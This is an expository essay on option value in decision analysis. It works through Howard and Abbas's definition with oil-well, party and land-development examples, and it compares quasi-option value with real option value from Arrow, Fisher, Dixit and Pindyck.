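# Option value in decision analysis: Howard and Abbas on the right to decide later

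## What Howard and Abbas mean by an option

Decision analysis is a method for choosing among courses of action when their results are uncertain. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1960s, and people use it in business, engineering, medicine, law and private life. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who died in 2024, gave the field its name. *Engineering Good Decisions* (Matheson 2026), a memoir with three co-authors, traces the name to a seminar for General Electric executives. One of them asked whether Howard's teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste, and Howard said it could, then spent the night thinking about how.

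Chapter 19 of Howard and Abbas's *Foundations of Decision Analysis* (2015) covers options. Outside finance, the word often just means "possibility". Howard defined an option more narrowly as a course of action that lets its holder decide again later, after learning something. Decision analysts can put a money value on that second decision, but they need a few other ideas from the field to do so.

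### Decisions and certain equivalents

A decision maker starts from what McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, call the decision basis: the alternatives open to her, what she knows and does not know about their results, and the values by which she ranks those results. The decision is a commitment of resources. In GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making*, Tom Spradlin of the Decision Analysis Society compares it to writing a check and delivering it to the payee. Shachter and Mandelbaum (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, apply a stricter test. They hold that a person has decided once she can no longer change her mind without loss, even if she is bound only by an informal understanding and whatever the official date. So merely putting off a choice does not give a person an option. Usually she has to commit something first, such as a fee or a deposit,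 to get the right to choose later.

An analyst compares uncertain results by converting each into a sure sum. Spradlin's example is a deal with equal chances of paying $0 and $2,000,000. Its expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is $1,000,000. A risk-averse person might find the deal as good as a sure $500,000, which is then her certain equivalent for it. A risk-neutral person's certain equivalent is the expected value, $1,000,000.

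The two figures differ because of the person's attitude to risk. Abbas and Howard represent this attitude with a utility function over money, which they call a u-curve. It gives every amount of money a number, its u-value, and for a risk-averse person it flattens as the amounts grow. The analyst averages the u-values of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability, and then finds the sure amount with that average u-value. For the person in the example, the u-value of $500,000 is halfway between those of $0 and $2,000,000.

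One family of curves makes the arithmetic short. If a person's aversion to risk stays the same at every level of wealth, Shachter and Mandelbaum show that her certain equivalent for an uncertain payoff X is

CE = −(1/r) · ln E[e^(−rX)],

where E stands for the expected value and r measures her risk aversion. The reciprocal, 1/r, is her risk tolerance, in dollars. Someone with such a curve who values the deal at $500,000 has a risk tolerance of about $820,000. Raise the tolerance to $10 million, as for a large company, and the same deal is worth about $950,000. Spradlin warns against reading risk tolerance as the most a person can afford to lose, although wealthier people generally have more of it.

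These curves also have what Shachter and Mandelbaum call the delta property, which means that adding a fixed sum to every payoff raises the certain equivalent by that sum. A person's buying price, the most she should pay to move from a worse situation to a better one, is then the difference between the two certain equivalents. With other u-curves, the buying price has to be calculated separately.

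The last concept is the clairvoyant, an imaginary person whom Chávez and Shachter (2013) describe in *Decision Flexibility* as able to answer any unambiguous question of fact. The clairvoyant can tell a gambler how the next coin will land, but answers only what she asks and cannot advise her to bet on horses instead. Because the questions must be unambiguous, an analyst has to state uncertainties precisely, for example by replacing "Is this a good site for a well?" with "Will a well here yield more than 100,000 barrels in its first year?" The value of clairvoyance is what it is worth to the decision maker to have an answer before she chooses, and no real test on the same question can be worth more to her.

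### The oil well

Howard defined an option in 2004 as "an alternative that provides a new decision situation after the revelation of information"; the wording appears in a comment by a former student, Smith (2004), in *Precise Decision Language*. Spradlin gives nearly the same definition and illustrates it with an oil well. A company can allocate the money to drill now, which is an alternative but not an option, because the company pays for the well and accepts the result. Or it can pay now to reserve the right to drill after geological testing. This is also an alternative, but it is an option because it leads to a second choice, whether to drill, which the company makes after seeing the test results.

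A stock option fits the definition. As McNamee and Celona explain, the holder of a call may buy a share at an agreed price, and she knows what the share is worth by the time she has to choose. But an option need not be a contract of that kind. McNamee and Celona also describe a bank choosing between 90-day and 180-day certificates of deposit. The 180-day certificate commits the bank for the whole period. With the 90-day certificate, the bank must choose again halfway, when it knows the new interest rates, so the shorter certificate is an option by Howard's definition. McNamee and Celona think analysts miss a good deal of value because they concentrate on the uncertainties and the up-front decision and sometimes neglect the decisions that come later. They recommend thinking explicitly about options, including the "real options" of investment theory.

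If the tests come back bad and the company decides not to drill, it has not wasted the reservation fee. Decision analysts judge a decision by what the decision maker knew when she made it, not by the outcome.

### With the right and without it

The value of an option is a difference between two certain equivalents:

value of the option = certain equivalent with the later decision right − certain equivalent without it.

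Mistakes arise in the second term. "Without the right" must mean with the best plan that the decision maker could fix today, as some invented figures for the oil well show. Drilling costs $1 million, with a 40 percent chance of finding oil worth $3 million and a 60 percent chance of a dry hole. The test is free and never wrong. The figures exclude the price of the reservation, because the question is what a company should be willing to pay for it. The example compares a risk-neutral company with one that has the $820,000 risk tolerance used earlier.

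| Certain equivalent of each plan | Risk-neutral company | Risk-averse company |
|---|---|---|
| Drill now | $200,000 | −$595,000 |
| Never drill | $0 | $0 |
| Decide after the test | $800,000 | $373,000 |
| **Value of the option** | **$600,000** | **$373,000** |

If the risk-neutral company had to decide today, it would drill, so its option is worth $800,000 less $200,000. An analyst who compared the reservation with never drilling would report $800,000, which wrongly includes the $200,000 the company could have had by drilling at once. The risk-averse company would never drill without the test, so its best fixed plan is not to drill, which is worth nothing. Comparing its option with drilling now would give $968,000, but most of that is the value of avoiding a well it would never have drilled. The second term therefore depends on which plan each company would choose today, even though both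 face the same geology and the same test.

Chávez and Shachter put this baseline into their formal definition of flexibility value. They write c for the commitment made now, r for the later reaction, e for the evidence that arrives between the two, X for the uncertain quantity, and v for the resulting value:

max_c E_e[ max_r E_X[ v(c, r, X) | e ] ] − max_(c, r) E_X[ v(c, r, X) ].

In the first term, the choice of r is inside the expectation over e, so the decision maker picks a separate reaction for each report she might receive. In the second, she picks c and r together, before any report. The formula uses expected values, but for someone who is not risk-neutral, certain equivalents replace them, as in the table.

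A free right to decide later can never have a negative value, because its holder could always ignore the evidence and carry out her fixed plan. Similarly, Shachter and Mandelbaum point out that adding an alternative never lowers a certain equivalent. Free rights are rare, though. Chávez and Shachter observe that the evidence usually costs money and that changing course brings switching costs. An analyst has to subtract both costs from the value of the alternative with the right, and a firm commitment may well then be worth more. On their account, a plan that can be revised is flexible only if the revision brings its owner more than she could have had otherwise.

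The calculation covers only uncertainties that someone has written into the model, the kind a clairvoyant could resolve. Chávez and Shachter contrast these with surprises nobody thought to list, which would take a psychic to foresee, such as the gambler's opponent having a heart attack when the coin lands. People often want to keep a choice open because of such surprises. Shachter and Mandelbaum try to allow for them by magnifying the uncertainty already in the model. They stretch the spread of payoffs by a factor k and call one situation more flexible than another if it has the higher certain equivalent for every k beyond some point. For a person with constant risk aversion, stretching the payoffs affects the ranking just as multiplying her risk aversion by k would, and as k grows each certain equivalent falls toward the worst case. The test therefore favors plans with a tolerable worst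 case. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it is only a substitute for accounting for the unlisted surprises, and Shachter and Mandelbaum concede that the test's assumptions are hard to justify.

### From information value to chapter 19

Howard came to options through his work on the value of information. Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, place him at Stanford among the leaders of the new field in the 1960s, with Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and John Pratt at Harvard. They trace the first use of the term "decision analysis" to a paper Howard published in 1966. His "Information Value Theory", on what it is worth to learn something before choosing, appeared the same year. His writing on options came almost three decades later. Chávez and Shachter (1995, online 2013) cite an unpublished 1994 manuscript called "Options". Howard, Miles and von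 Winterfeldt (2007), in *The Foundations of Decision Analysis Revisited*, list a chapter by Howard with the same title in *Wise Choices* (Harvard Business School Press, 1996).

The definition drew criticism in 2004. Howard (2004), in *Speaking of Decisions*, proposed to rid the field of terms that were inaccurate, arcane or unnecessary, replacing "utility" with "u-value" and "dependence" with "relevance", for example. Four colleagues published comments. Kirkwood (2004), in *Prospects for a Decision Language*, doubted that new words would be worth the risk of cutting decision analysts off from neighboring fields. Smith shared that worry and also objected to "option", which Smith would use for the downstream decision, not for the alternative that leads to it. This matches how people talk. They say that a contract contains an option clause, but they don't call the whole contract an option, and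 "you will have the option to" refers to a choice still to come.

Smith has the better case on usage. In the oil well example, Howard's option is the reservation, and Smith's is the later choice between drilling and walking away that the reservation makes possible. For the risk-neutral company, the situation with the reservation is worth $800,000, but the later choice adds only $600,000 to what the company could have had without it. The value of the option is the $600,000, so it measures what Smith wanted to call the option. Howard's usage still has a practical merit. A company can choose today to pay for a reservation but can't yet make the downstream decision, and an analyst who thinks of options as alternatives will look for them while the list of alternatives is still open. Spradlin urges decision makers to do this. Howard discussed "option" again in *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)*,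 along with "random variable", "expected value" and several other disputed terms.

The chapter on options in the 2015 textbook is in Part 7, "Advanced Information Gathering", between a chapter on valuing information from several sources and one on detectors that can give more than two indications. McNamee and Celona instead put options among the typical corporate applications, right after bidding and investment. The textbook's arrangement suggests that Abbas and Howard regard an option chiefly as a way of using information. A table of contents is thin evidence, but this one agrees with Howard's definition, in which the new decision comes "after the revelation of information". In the oil example, if the company had the reservation but not the test, it could still choose later, but it would know no more than it does today, so the right would add nothing to the best plan it could fix now.

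## A party whose place can be changed later

The party problem is a standard teaching example in decision analysis, and Abbas and Howard give it a chapter. A host must choose where to hold a party before she knows the weather. David Heckerman, one of Howard's doctoral students, uses a version with two places, indoors and outdoors, in *Heckerthoughts* (2023). Chávez and Shachter add a porch, which is nearly as good as the garden in sunshine and gives some shelter from rain. Their payoffs show what each party would be worth to the host:

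| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | $100 | $0 |
| Porch | $90 | $20 |
| Indoors | $40 | $50 |

Suppose the chance of sun is 0.7 and the host is risk-neutral. Outdoors is then worth 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $0 = $70. The porch is worth $69 and indoors $43, so if she has to fix the place today, she should choose the garden. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.7 as the chance of rain. That must be a slip, because the host would then do best indoors, for $47, and the paper's other figures fit a 0.7 chance of sun.)

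### The porch with a right to move

Chávez and Shachter now make the porch a soft commitment. A host who chooses it will get a meteorologist's report on the day for $1 and can then move the plates and tables to the garden or the living room for $5. Outdoors and indoors remain firm commitments. The porch is an option in Howard's sense because it leads to a new choice after the host has learned something.

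The meteorologist's report is right 90 percent of the time, whether the day turns out sunny or rainy. Out of 100 days, 70 are sunny, and the meteorologist predicts sun on 63 of them and rain on 7. On the 30 rainy days, the meteorologist predicts rain 27 times and sun 3 times. So the host hears "sun" on 66 days, of which 63, or about 95 percent, turn out sunny. She hears "rain" on 34 days, of which 27, or about 79 percent, turn out rainy.

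After a report of sun, the garden is worth $95.45, or $90.45 once she has paid to move. Staying on the porch is worth $86.82, so she moves out. After a report of rain, the living room is worth $47.94, or $42.94 after the move, against $34.41 on the porch, so she moves in. The whole plan is worth

0.66 × $90.45 + 0.34 × $42.94 − $1 = $73.30.

The best fixed plan is worth $70, so the option is worth $3.30. Chávez and Shachter round their intermediate results, get $72.9 for the plan with the option, and put the option's value at about three dollars.

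The value of a right to change course depends a good deal on where its holder has to start. A host who starts on the porch moves after either forecast, so she pays the $5 every time. If she could instead start in the garden and move indoors only after a bad forecast, she would have to move on just 34 days out of 100. That plan would be worth $76.60, and the right to move would be worth $6.60, twice as much as when she starts on the porch.

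### The forecast and the right need each other

A forecast and the right to move the party would each be useless to the host without the other.

| What the host has | Best plan is worth | Gain over $70 |
|---|---|---|
| A free forecast, but the place is already fixed | $70 | $0 |
| Free moving, but no forecast | $70 | $0 |
| A $1 forecast and $5 moving | $73.30 | $3.30 |
| A free forecast and free moving | $79.30 | $9.30 |
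| A clairvoyant and free moving | $85 | $15 |

A forecast that arrives after she has committed to the garden is worth nothing in this model, which includes no other decision it could affect. The right to move the party for free is also worth nothing without a forecast, because on the day she knows only what she knew before, and the garden is still the best place. If she has both for free, she gains $9.30. It would be a mistake to divide this sum between them, because each adds the full $9.30 when she already has the other. An analyst who valued each on the assumption that she had the other, and then added the results, would report $18.60, twice the actual gain.

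A host who learns the weather for certain from the clairvoyant gets $100 in the garden on sunny days and $50 indoors on rainy ones, which averages $85. Neither a forecast nor the right to move the party can raise her average above that, so any option on the party's place is worth at most $15 to her. Merkhofer (1977), in *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility*, showed more generally that information is worth no more to a decision maker, however much freedom of action she has, than perfect information would be if she had kept all her freedom.

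Costs quickly reduce the option's value. With the $1 forecast, the option is no longer worthwhile once a move costs $8.30, and the host should book the garden. The forecast's accuracy matters as much. If moving still costs $5, the meteorologist must be right at least about 84 percent of the time for the porch to be worth choosing.

### A more cautious host

A risk-averse host dislikes the garden because a wet party there is worth nothing. If she has an exponential u-curve with a risk tolerance of $100, the porch becomes her best fixed plan. For a more cautious host, with a tolerance of $10, the best fixed plan is to hold the party indoors.

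| Certain equivalent | Risk-neutral | Tolerance $100 | Tolerance $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | $70.00 | $58.43 | $12.04 |
| Porch, no right to move | $69.00 | $63.45 | $32.02 |
| Indoors | $43.00 | $42.90 | $42.10 |
| Porch with forecast and right to move | $73.30 | $68.98 | $45.83 |
| **Value of the option** | **$3.30** | **about $5.50** | **$3.73** |

As the host's risk tolerance falls, the value of the option rises and then falls. At a tolerance of $100, risk aversion lowers the value of the best fixed plan by $6.55 but lowers the value of the plan with the right to move by only $4.32, because the forecast removes much of the risk. At $10, the forecast's errors begin to matter. The host no longer trusts a report of sun enough to go into the garden, so she stays on the porch and moves only if she hears "rain". At $2, she should refuse the option and hold the party indoors, where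 she is sure of at least $40.

No general rule links risk aversion to the value of information. In *The Determinants of Information Value*, Hilton (1981) found that some features of an information source affect its value in a consistent direction, but that features of the decision and the decision maker do not. Hilton also showed that more alternatives do not always make information more valuable. For example, clairvoyance is worth $18.77 to the host with a tolerance of $100. Without the porch, her best fixed plan would be the garden, at $58.43, and clairvoyance would be worth $23.79. The porch already protects her against some of the harm that a forecast would help her avoid.

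Abbas, Bakır, Klutke and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, studied the narrower case of people deciding whether to accept an uncertain investment. If two people would both reject it without further information, the more risk-averse one values information less. If both would accept it, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more, because she has more to gain from avoiding the bad outcomes. This second result can fail when the information only narrows the range of outcomes.

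*The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) includes an oil well example that fits the second result. Bickel gives the well's value a normal distribution centered on $10 million, and its standard deviation is twice that. Perfect information about that value is worth $3.96 million to a risk-neutral company and $4.90 million to one with a risk tolerance of $100 million. Both companies would drill without the information. In the earlier oil example, the risk-averse company valued its option less than the risk-neutral one did, but those two companies started from different plans.

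### What the host should pay

All these values are differences between certain equivalents. A host haggling with a meteorologist needs to know the buying price, which is the most she should pay. For every host so far, the buying price equals the difference between certain equivalents because her u-curve has the delta property.

They come apart with a logarithmic u-curve, another subject with its own chapter in the textbook. Suppose the host has $100 of wealth and measures the u-value of any final wealth by its natural logarithm. Her best fixed plan is the porch, with a certain equivalent of $65.53. Free clairvoyance would raise this to $83.46, an increase of $17.93. To find the buying price b, she deducts it from her wealth in both kinds of weather and looks for the value that makes her indifferent:

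0.7 ln(200 − b) + 0.3 ln(150 − b) = 0.7 ln 190 + 0.3 ln 120.

The solution is $17.75. If she paid $17.93, she would be slightly worse off than if she had never consulted the clairvoyant. A person with this curve becomes more risk-averse as she gets poorer, and paying for the answer makes her poorer. The party is still a gamble when she pays, so the payment lowers her certain equivalent by more than the amount she pays.

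The eighteen-cent gap hardly matters here, but most u-curves can't avoid such gaps altogether. The increase in certain equivalent equals the buying price in every decision problem only if the u-curve is linear or exponential. Ali Abbas and Gordon Hazen prove this in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, which won the 2025 best paper award of the journal *Decision Analysis*. They credit the result to a 1999 paper by Hazen and Jayavel Sounderpandian and give a cleaner proof. They take a gamble and a sum c, and construct a choice in which information raises the certain equivalent by exactly c. If the buying price is also c, then deducting c from the gamble must lower the gamble's certain equivalent by c. This is the delta property, which only linear and exponential curves have.

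In practice, analysts often subtract one certain equivalent from the other even without the delta property, which makes the answer an approximation. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) sets out the method for influence diagrams, which show decisions and uncertainties as nodes joined by arrows. The analyst draws an arrow from the weather to the choice of place, to show that the host will know the weather when she chooses, then solves the diagram again and subtracts the old certain equivalent from the new one.

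A gain in average u-value is a worse guide, even with an exponential curve. Abbas and Hazen imagine two departments of one organization. The first can take nothing or an even gamble on winning or losing $1,000. The second can take a sure $1,000 or a gamble with a 90 percent chance of winning $2,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing $2,000. At a risk tolerance of $3,000, the buying price of knowing the gamble's outcome is about $460 in the first department and $620 in the second. Yet the first department would report the larger gain in u-value, so a head office that ranked requests by that gain would favor the first department's request, even though its information is worth less.

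### Does flexibility need a measure of its own?

Shachter and Mandelbaum attribute to Merkhofer the view that a decision analysis already includes flexibility. This is right for the party as modeled. The $73.30 comes from a decision tree in which the host moves the party whenever moving pays, so it already includes the value of the right to move. People often want to credit a plan for flexibility on top of its expected value, but here that would count the same right twice. If a move cost $10, for example, the porch plan would be worth $69.20, and the host should book the garden for $70. An analyst who added $3 for flexibility would wrongly send her to the porch.

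The same caution applies to option-pricing methods borrowed from finance. Smith and Nau (1995), in *Valuing Risky Projects*, show that option pricing and decision analysis give consistent results when analysts apply both correctly. An option price is therefore another way to value a project with its later choices, and adding it to a decision tree that already contains those choices would count their value twice.

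In a related result, Chávez and Shachter prove that the least brittle choice, in the simplest sense of their term, is always the one with the highest expected value. A place's brittleness in this sense is the average amount by which it falls short of the best place for the weather that actually comes. The best place for the weather yields $85 on average, and subtracting each place's expected value from that gives a brittleness of $15 for the garden, $16 for the porch and $42 for the living room.

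Chávez and Shachter want more because no tree is complete. They call the uncertainties that a clairvoyant could resolve "small world" and the unlisted surprises "large world". In their example, a planner has to get missionaries across a river with cannibals on both banks. The planner allows for a snapped oar and a sudden storm, but the boat springs a leak and everyone drowns. A planner can't list every such event, though critics will say afterwards that the plan was bad. Chávez and Shachter think that trying to list them all would be infeasible and probably incoherent.

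Problems arise even when nothing bizarre happens. *Decision Theory with the Magic Parts Highlighted*, a forum post, uses the same party and three places to raise the question of what counts as rain. It could be one drop or a downpour, and it might fall only in the back yard. The host could also set up outside and leave the cake indoors. Someone has to reduce all this to three places and two kinds of weather before calculating anything, and the calculation can't show whether they left out something important.

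The objection to the complete tree is sound, but the proposed measures do not solve the problem. Chávez and Shachter offer a second version of brittleness, in which the host's later belief about the chance of sun is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They average how far each place falls short of the best one for each belief. The average shortfall is $7.29 for the porch, $12.29 for the garden (the paper prints $12.74) and about $17.30 for the living room, so the porch counts as the most flexible. But at the 0.8 chance of sun that they use in this part of the paper, the garden is worth $80 and the porch only $76.

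The porch scores highest because it would be the best place for a host who thought sun and rain equally likely. The expected value of each place changes in a straight line with the chance of sun, so its average over all beliefs equals its value at a chance of one half. The measure does not use this host's own beliefs about the weather, and it still leaves out surprises that nobody listed.

Shachter and Mandelbaum's test, which stretches the spread of payoffs, gives yet another answer. The plan with the best worst case ranks first, and that is the living room, which yields at least $40. It beats the porch with the right to move, where the host can guarantee only $34, by going indoors whatever the forecast. So a party that nobody can move counts as more flexible than one that the host can move. Shachter and Mandelbaum accept that this can happen, because they distinguish robust flexibility,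 which means doing tolerably well whatever happens, from adaptive flexibility, which means being able to react, and a robust plan may rank above an adaptive one on their test. The test may suit a host who fears the worst, but it doesn't measure what the right to move is worth to her.

She would do better to put a rough allowance for surprises into the tree. If she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that something other than rain will spoil the garden, and that moving the party would then save her $40 after the cost of the move, the right to move is worth another $2. This is a guess, but she can question the 5 percent and the $40 separately, which she could not do if she simply added $2 for flexibility. She should also allow for surprises that count against the porch, such as a leaking roof or a meteorologist who fails to call.

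## A piece of land that can be built on only once

Unlike the party host, who could always carry the tables back, people who clear a forest can't put it back. In 1974, economists began to work out how an analyst should allow for this. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, repeated a complaint that studies of pollution had treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. In both papers, building is irreversible, and the planner learns more over time about the value of the untouched land.

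In a conventional analysis, planners replace the forest's uncertain worth with its average and build if the building is worth more. Henry showed that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. A planner who leaves the forest alone can still build if she learns that it is worth little, but once she has built, she cannot restore the forest if she learns that it was worth a great deal.

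### Quasi-option value and the value of the right

An invented example shows how much this matters. The landowner is risk-neutral, and all amounts are present values in millions of dollars. A building yields 4 in the first period and 10 in the second. Untouched land yields nothing in the first period. In the second, it yields 30 with probability 0.3, perhaps because biologists find a valuable plant there, and otherwise nothing. The owner learns whether untouched land will yield 30 or nothing before the second period starts.

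If she builds now, she gets 14. If she waits, she keeps the land when it proves valuable and builds when it doesn't, which is worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16. If she waited but learned nothing, she would build late for a sure 10, because never building would yield an average of only 9.

| | First-period yield of 4 | First-period yield of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 14 | 20 |
| Wait and learn | 16 | 16 |
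| Wait without learning, then build | 10 | 10 |
| Never build | 9 | 9 |
| Quasi-option value | 6 | 6 |
| **Value of the right to decide later** | **2** | **0** |

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) uses Arrow and Fisher's term "quasi-option value" for the value of learning, given that the owner has postponed building. Here that is 16 − 10 = 6. Howard and Abbas instead compare waiting with the best plan she could fix today, which is to build at once, so by their measure the right to decide later is worth only 16 − 14 = 2.

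In the second column, the building yields 10 in the first period. The quasi-option value is still 6, because it does not depend on the first-period yield. But the owner should build now, for 20, and the right to decide later is worth nothing to her. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not by itself justify delay. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke gave the rule that one should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the land example, waiting costs the owner the first-period yield, so she should wait when it is 4 and build when it is 10, and she is indifferent at 6.

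With poor information, too, quasi-option value can be positive while the right to decide later is worth nothing. Suppose waiting brings only a report that is equally likely to be right whether or not the land is valuable. With a first-period yield of 4, quasi-option value is positive if the report is right more than 54 percent of the time, but waiting beats building only if the report is right more than 85 percent of the time.

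The case for waiting does not depend on risk aversion either. In this example risk aversion favors building now, because building pays a sure 14 while waiting may pay only 10. An owner with an exponential u-curve and a risk tolerance of $10 million would put the certain equivalent of waiting at 13 and build now. So would any owner with such a curve and a tolerance below about $17.5 million.

### The same problem as an investment

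Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar argument about firms in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), gives a simple example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and from next year they will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a factory built today is worth $1,100, for an expected gain of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected gain is $386 in today's money, so the flexibility to wait is worth $86.

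Pindyck describes investing as "killing" the option to invest later, and counts the lost option as part of the cost. The factory's full cost is then $800 + $386 = $1,186, more than the $1,100 it is worth. If the factory cost less than $642 to build, the firm should build at once, because the revenue it would lose by waiting would outweigh the benefit of seeing the price first.

Real option value, in Dixit and Pindyck's sense, is the value of being able to invest now or later, with learning, minus the value of having to invest now or never. For the land this is 16 − 14 = 2, the same as Howard and Abbas's measure. The two measures can differ because the owner could commit today to building later. Suppose that building in the first period lost 3 instead of earning 4. Building now would be worth 7, never building 9, and a fixed plan to build in the second period 10. Real option value would be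 16 − 9 = 7, while the right to decide after learning would be worth 16 − 10 = 6. The extra 1 is what the owner gains from being allowed to build later, even if she learns nothing.

Economists disputed for some years whether quasi-option value and real option value were the same thing. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) argued that they were formally equivalent, which would have let environmental economists borrow freely from investment theory. Fisher's proof takes the value of the best plan with learning, subtracts the value of the best plan without it, and cancels the terms that appear in both. The cancellation is valid only if both plans start by waiting. In the land example, the best plan without learning starts by building, so the true difference is 2, but Fisher's formula gives 6. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry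 Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Mensink and Requate pointed out the error in 2005 and Fisher conceded it that year. The 2015 paper doubles the amounts in the widget example and finds a real option value of $173 and a quasi-option value of $227. It concludes that quasi-option value is of limited use in applied work.

Traeger views quasi-option value more favorably, which shows how much of the benefit of waiting comes from learning. But Traeger's rule for using it also requires the value of being able to build later without learning. The owner should build now only if the advantage of building now over never building exceeds the sum of these two values. In the land example, that advantage is 14 − 9 = 5 and the sum is 6 + 1 = 7, so she should wait. Comparing the value of waiting, 16, with the value of building now, 14, gives the same answer with less work.

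Analysts define quasi-option value in two ways. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the better choice between developing now and preserving forever, which for this land is 2. The chapter notes that some analysts instead subtract the value of preserving forever, which gives 7. A reader who finds a quasi-option value in a report needs to check what the analyst subtracted. As with the party's flexibility, it would be wrong to add the figure to the other benefits of preserving a forest. The OECD quotes Freeman and colleagues, who point out that someone who already knows the best sequence of decisions has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

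There are few estimates from real cases. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) found a much larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. The compensation respondents implicitly required for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. The sample was small and the payment hypothetical, so the survey is weak evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere.

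### How much better than its cost must a project be?

In the two-period examples the uncertainty ends after one step. Pindyck also describes a model, first studied by McDonald and Siegel, in which a project's value V keeps changing by random percentages and the firm can invest a fixed sum I at any time. The firm should invest only once V reaches a threshold V*:

V* = I · β / (β − 1),

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² ).

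Here r is the risk-free interest rate and σ is the volatility of the project's value. The cost of waiting, δ, is a yearly percentage of that value and can stand for lost income or for the entry of competitors. With r and δ both at 4 percent and σ at 20 percent, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. That threshold rises to about 2.8 times the cost if volatility is 30 percent. If volatility stays at 20 percent but δ doubles to 8 percent, the threshold falls to about 1.4 times the cost.

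Greater uncertainty thus makes the right to invest more valuable and its holder slower to use it. In the mid-1980s, oil prices had fallen but seemed harder to predict. Pindyck suggests that this uncertainty is why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases while spending less on developing them.

### Demolition, rivals and trial plots

Irreversibility is often a matter of price. Suppose that the owner can demolish the building at the start of the second period and restore the land, at a total cost of R. If she builds now, she collects 4, then restores the land if it proves valuable and keeps the building if it doesn't. This is worth

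4 + 0.3 × (30 − R) + 0.7 × 10 = 20 − 0.3R,

which beats waiting when R is below about 13.3. Between 13.3 and 20 she would still demolish if the land proved valuable, but she would do better to wait in the first place. Above 20, demolition is never worthwhile and the building might as well be permanent. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* likewise uses a single parameter for the degree of reversibility.

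If demolition is cheap, building is itself an option by Howard's definition. At R = 5, building now is worth 18.5, and the right to decide later is worth 4.5, more than twice what it was worth when she could use it only by waiting. Restoration may also be imperfect. The OECD observes that a secondary forest can grow where a primary forest stood, but with different ecological features. If the restored land were worth 20 when the original would have been worth 30, the loss would have the same effect as a demolition cost of 10.

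Waiting can close off choices too. Suppose someone else may take the land before the second period, leaving the owner nothing. Waiting is then worth 16 only if she keeps the land, and she should build now if the chance of losing it exceeds 12.5 percent. At 20 percent, waiting is worth 12.8, although quasi-option value is still 4.8. The OECD points out that both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects in climate policy, since money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and warming during a delay may be irreversible.

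So far, the owner has learned the land's worth whether or not she built on it. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the case where only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, produces the information. The reason to wait can then disappear. If the owner can learn the land's worth only by building, waiting is worth 10 and building now is worth 14, so she should build now.

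The owner might do better with a trial. Suppose building on a tenth of the land would reveal the value of the rest, and all yields are proportional to area. The built tenth yields 0.4 and then 1, and the other nine tenths are worth 0.3 × 27 + 0.7 × 9 = 14.4, for a total of 15.8. This is almost as good as learning by waiting. The basic example leaves out such plans because it allows only an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the owner can choose how much to develop.

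She could also pay a clairvoyant to tell her today whether the land is valuable. She could then build at once if it isn't, and her position would be worth 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 14 = 18.8 before the fee. If she could otherwise learn the answer free by waiting, she should pay at most 2.8 to learn it now.

### Decision trees and market prices

All these figures rest on the owner's own probabilities. Finance uses option pricing, which starts from market prices instead. Pindyck applies it to the widget factory. Next year the right to build will be worth $850 if the price rises and nothing if it falls. Suppose the firm also sells 8.5 borrowed widgets, which it will have to buy back. The right and this debt together come to −$425 whichever way the price moves. Because the combination is riskless, it must earn the riskless interest rate, so the right is worth $386 today, as before.

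The method works only if widgets, or something whose price moves exactly with theirs, can be traded. If neither can be traded, Pindyck recommends working through the decisions directly, as in a tree, but warns that the analyst then can't derive a correct discount rate from theory without assuming something about attitudes to risk. Lander and Shenoy (1999), in *Modeling and Valuing Real Options Using Influence Diagrams*, add that a single risk-adjusted rate rarely suits a tree that contains an option, because the option's risk changes as the price moves. The analyst would already need to know the option's value to find the right rate. Certain equivalents avoid part of this problem, since the u-curve accounts for risk and the discount rate needs to cover only time.

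The two methods also measure different quantities. Smith (1999) explains in *Much Ado About Options?* that decision analysts calculate what a project is worth to a person or firm with particular beliefs and preferences, while finance theorists calculate what it would sell for if it were traded. Smith thinks decision analysts are wrong to dismiss market methods just because a perfect hedge is rarely available, since they can still use market prices for the risks that are traded.

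In *Valuing Oil Properties*, Smith and McCardle (1998) do this for an oil field. The company can hedge the oil price with futures contracts, but no security pays out according to how fast oil flows from one reservoir. So for each possible oil price, they calculate a certain equivalent over the production rate, using the company's own probabilities and an exponential u-curve. They then average these certain equivalents with probabilities inferred from market prices, and discount at the risk-free rate.

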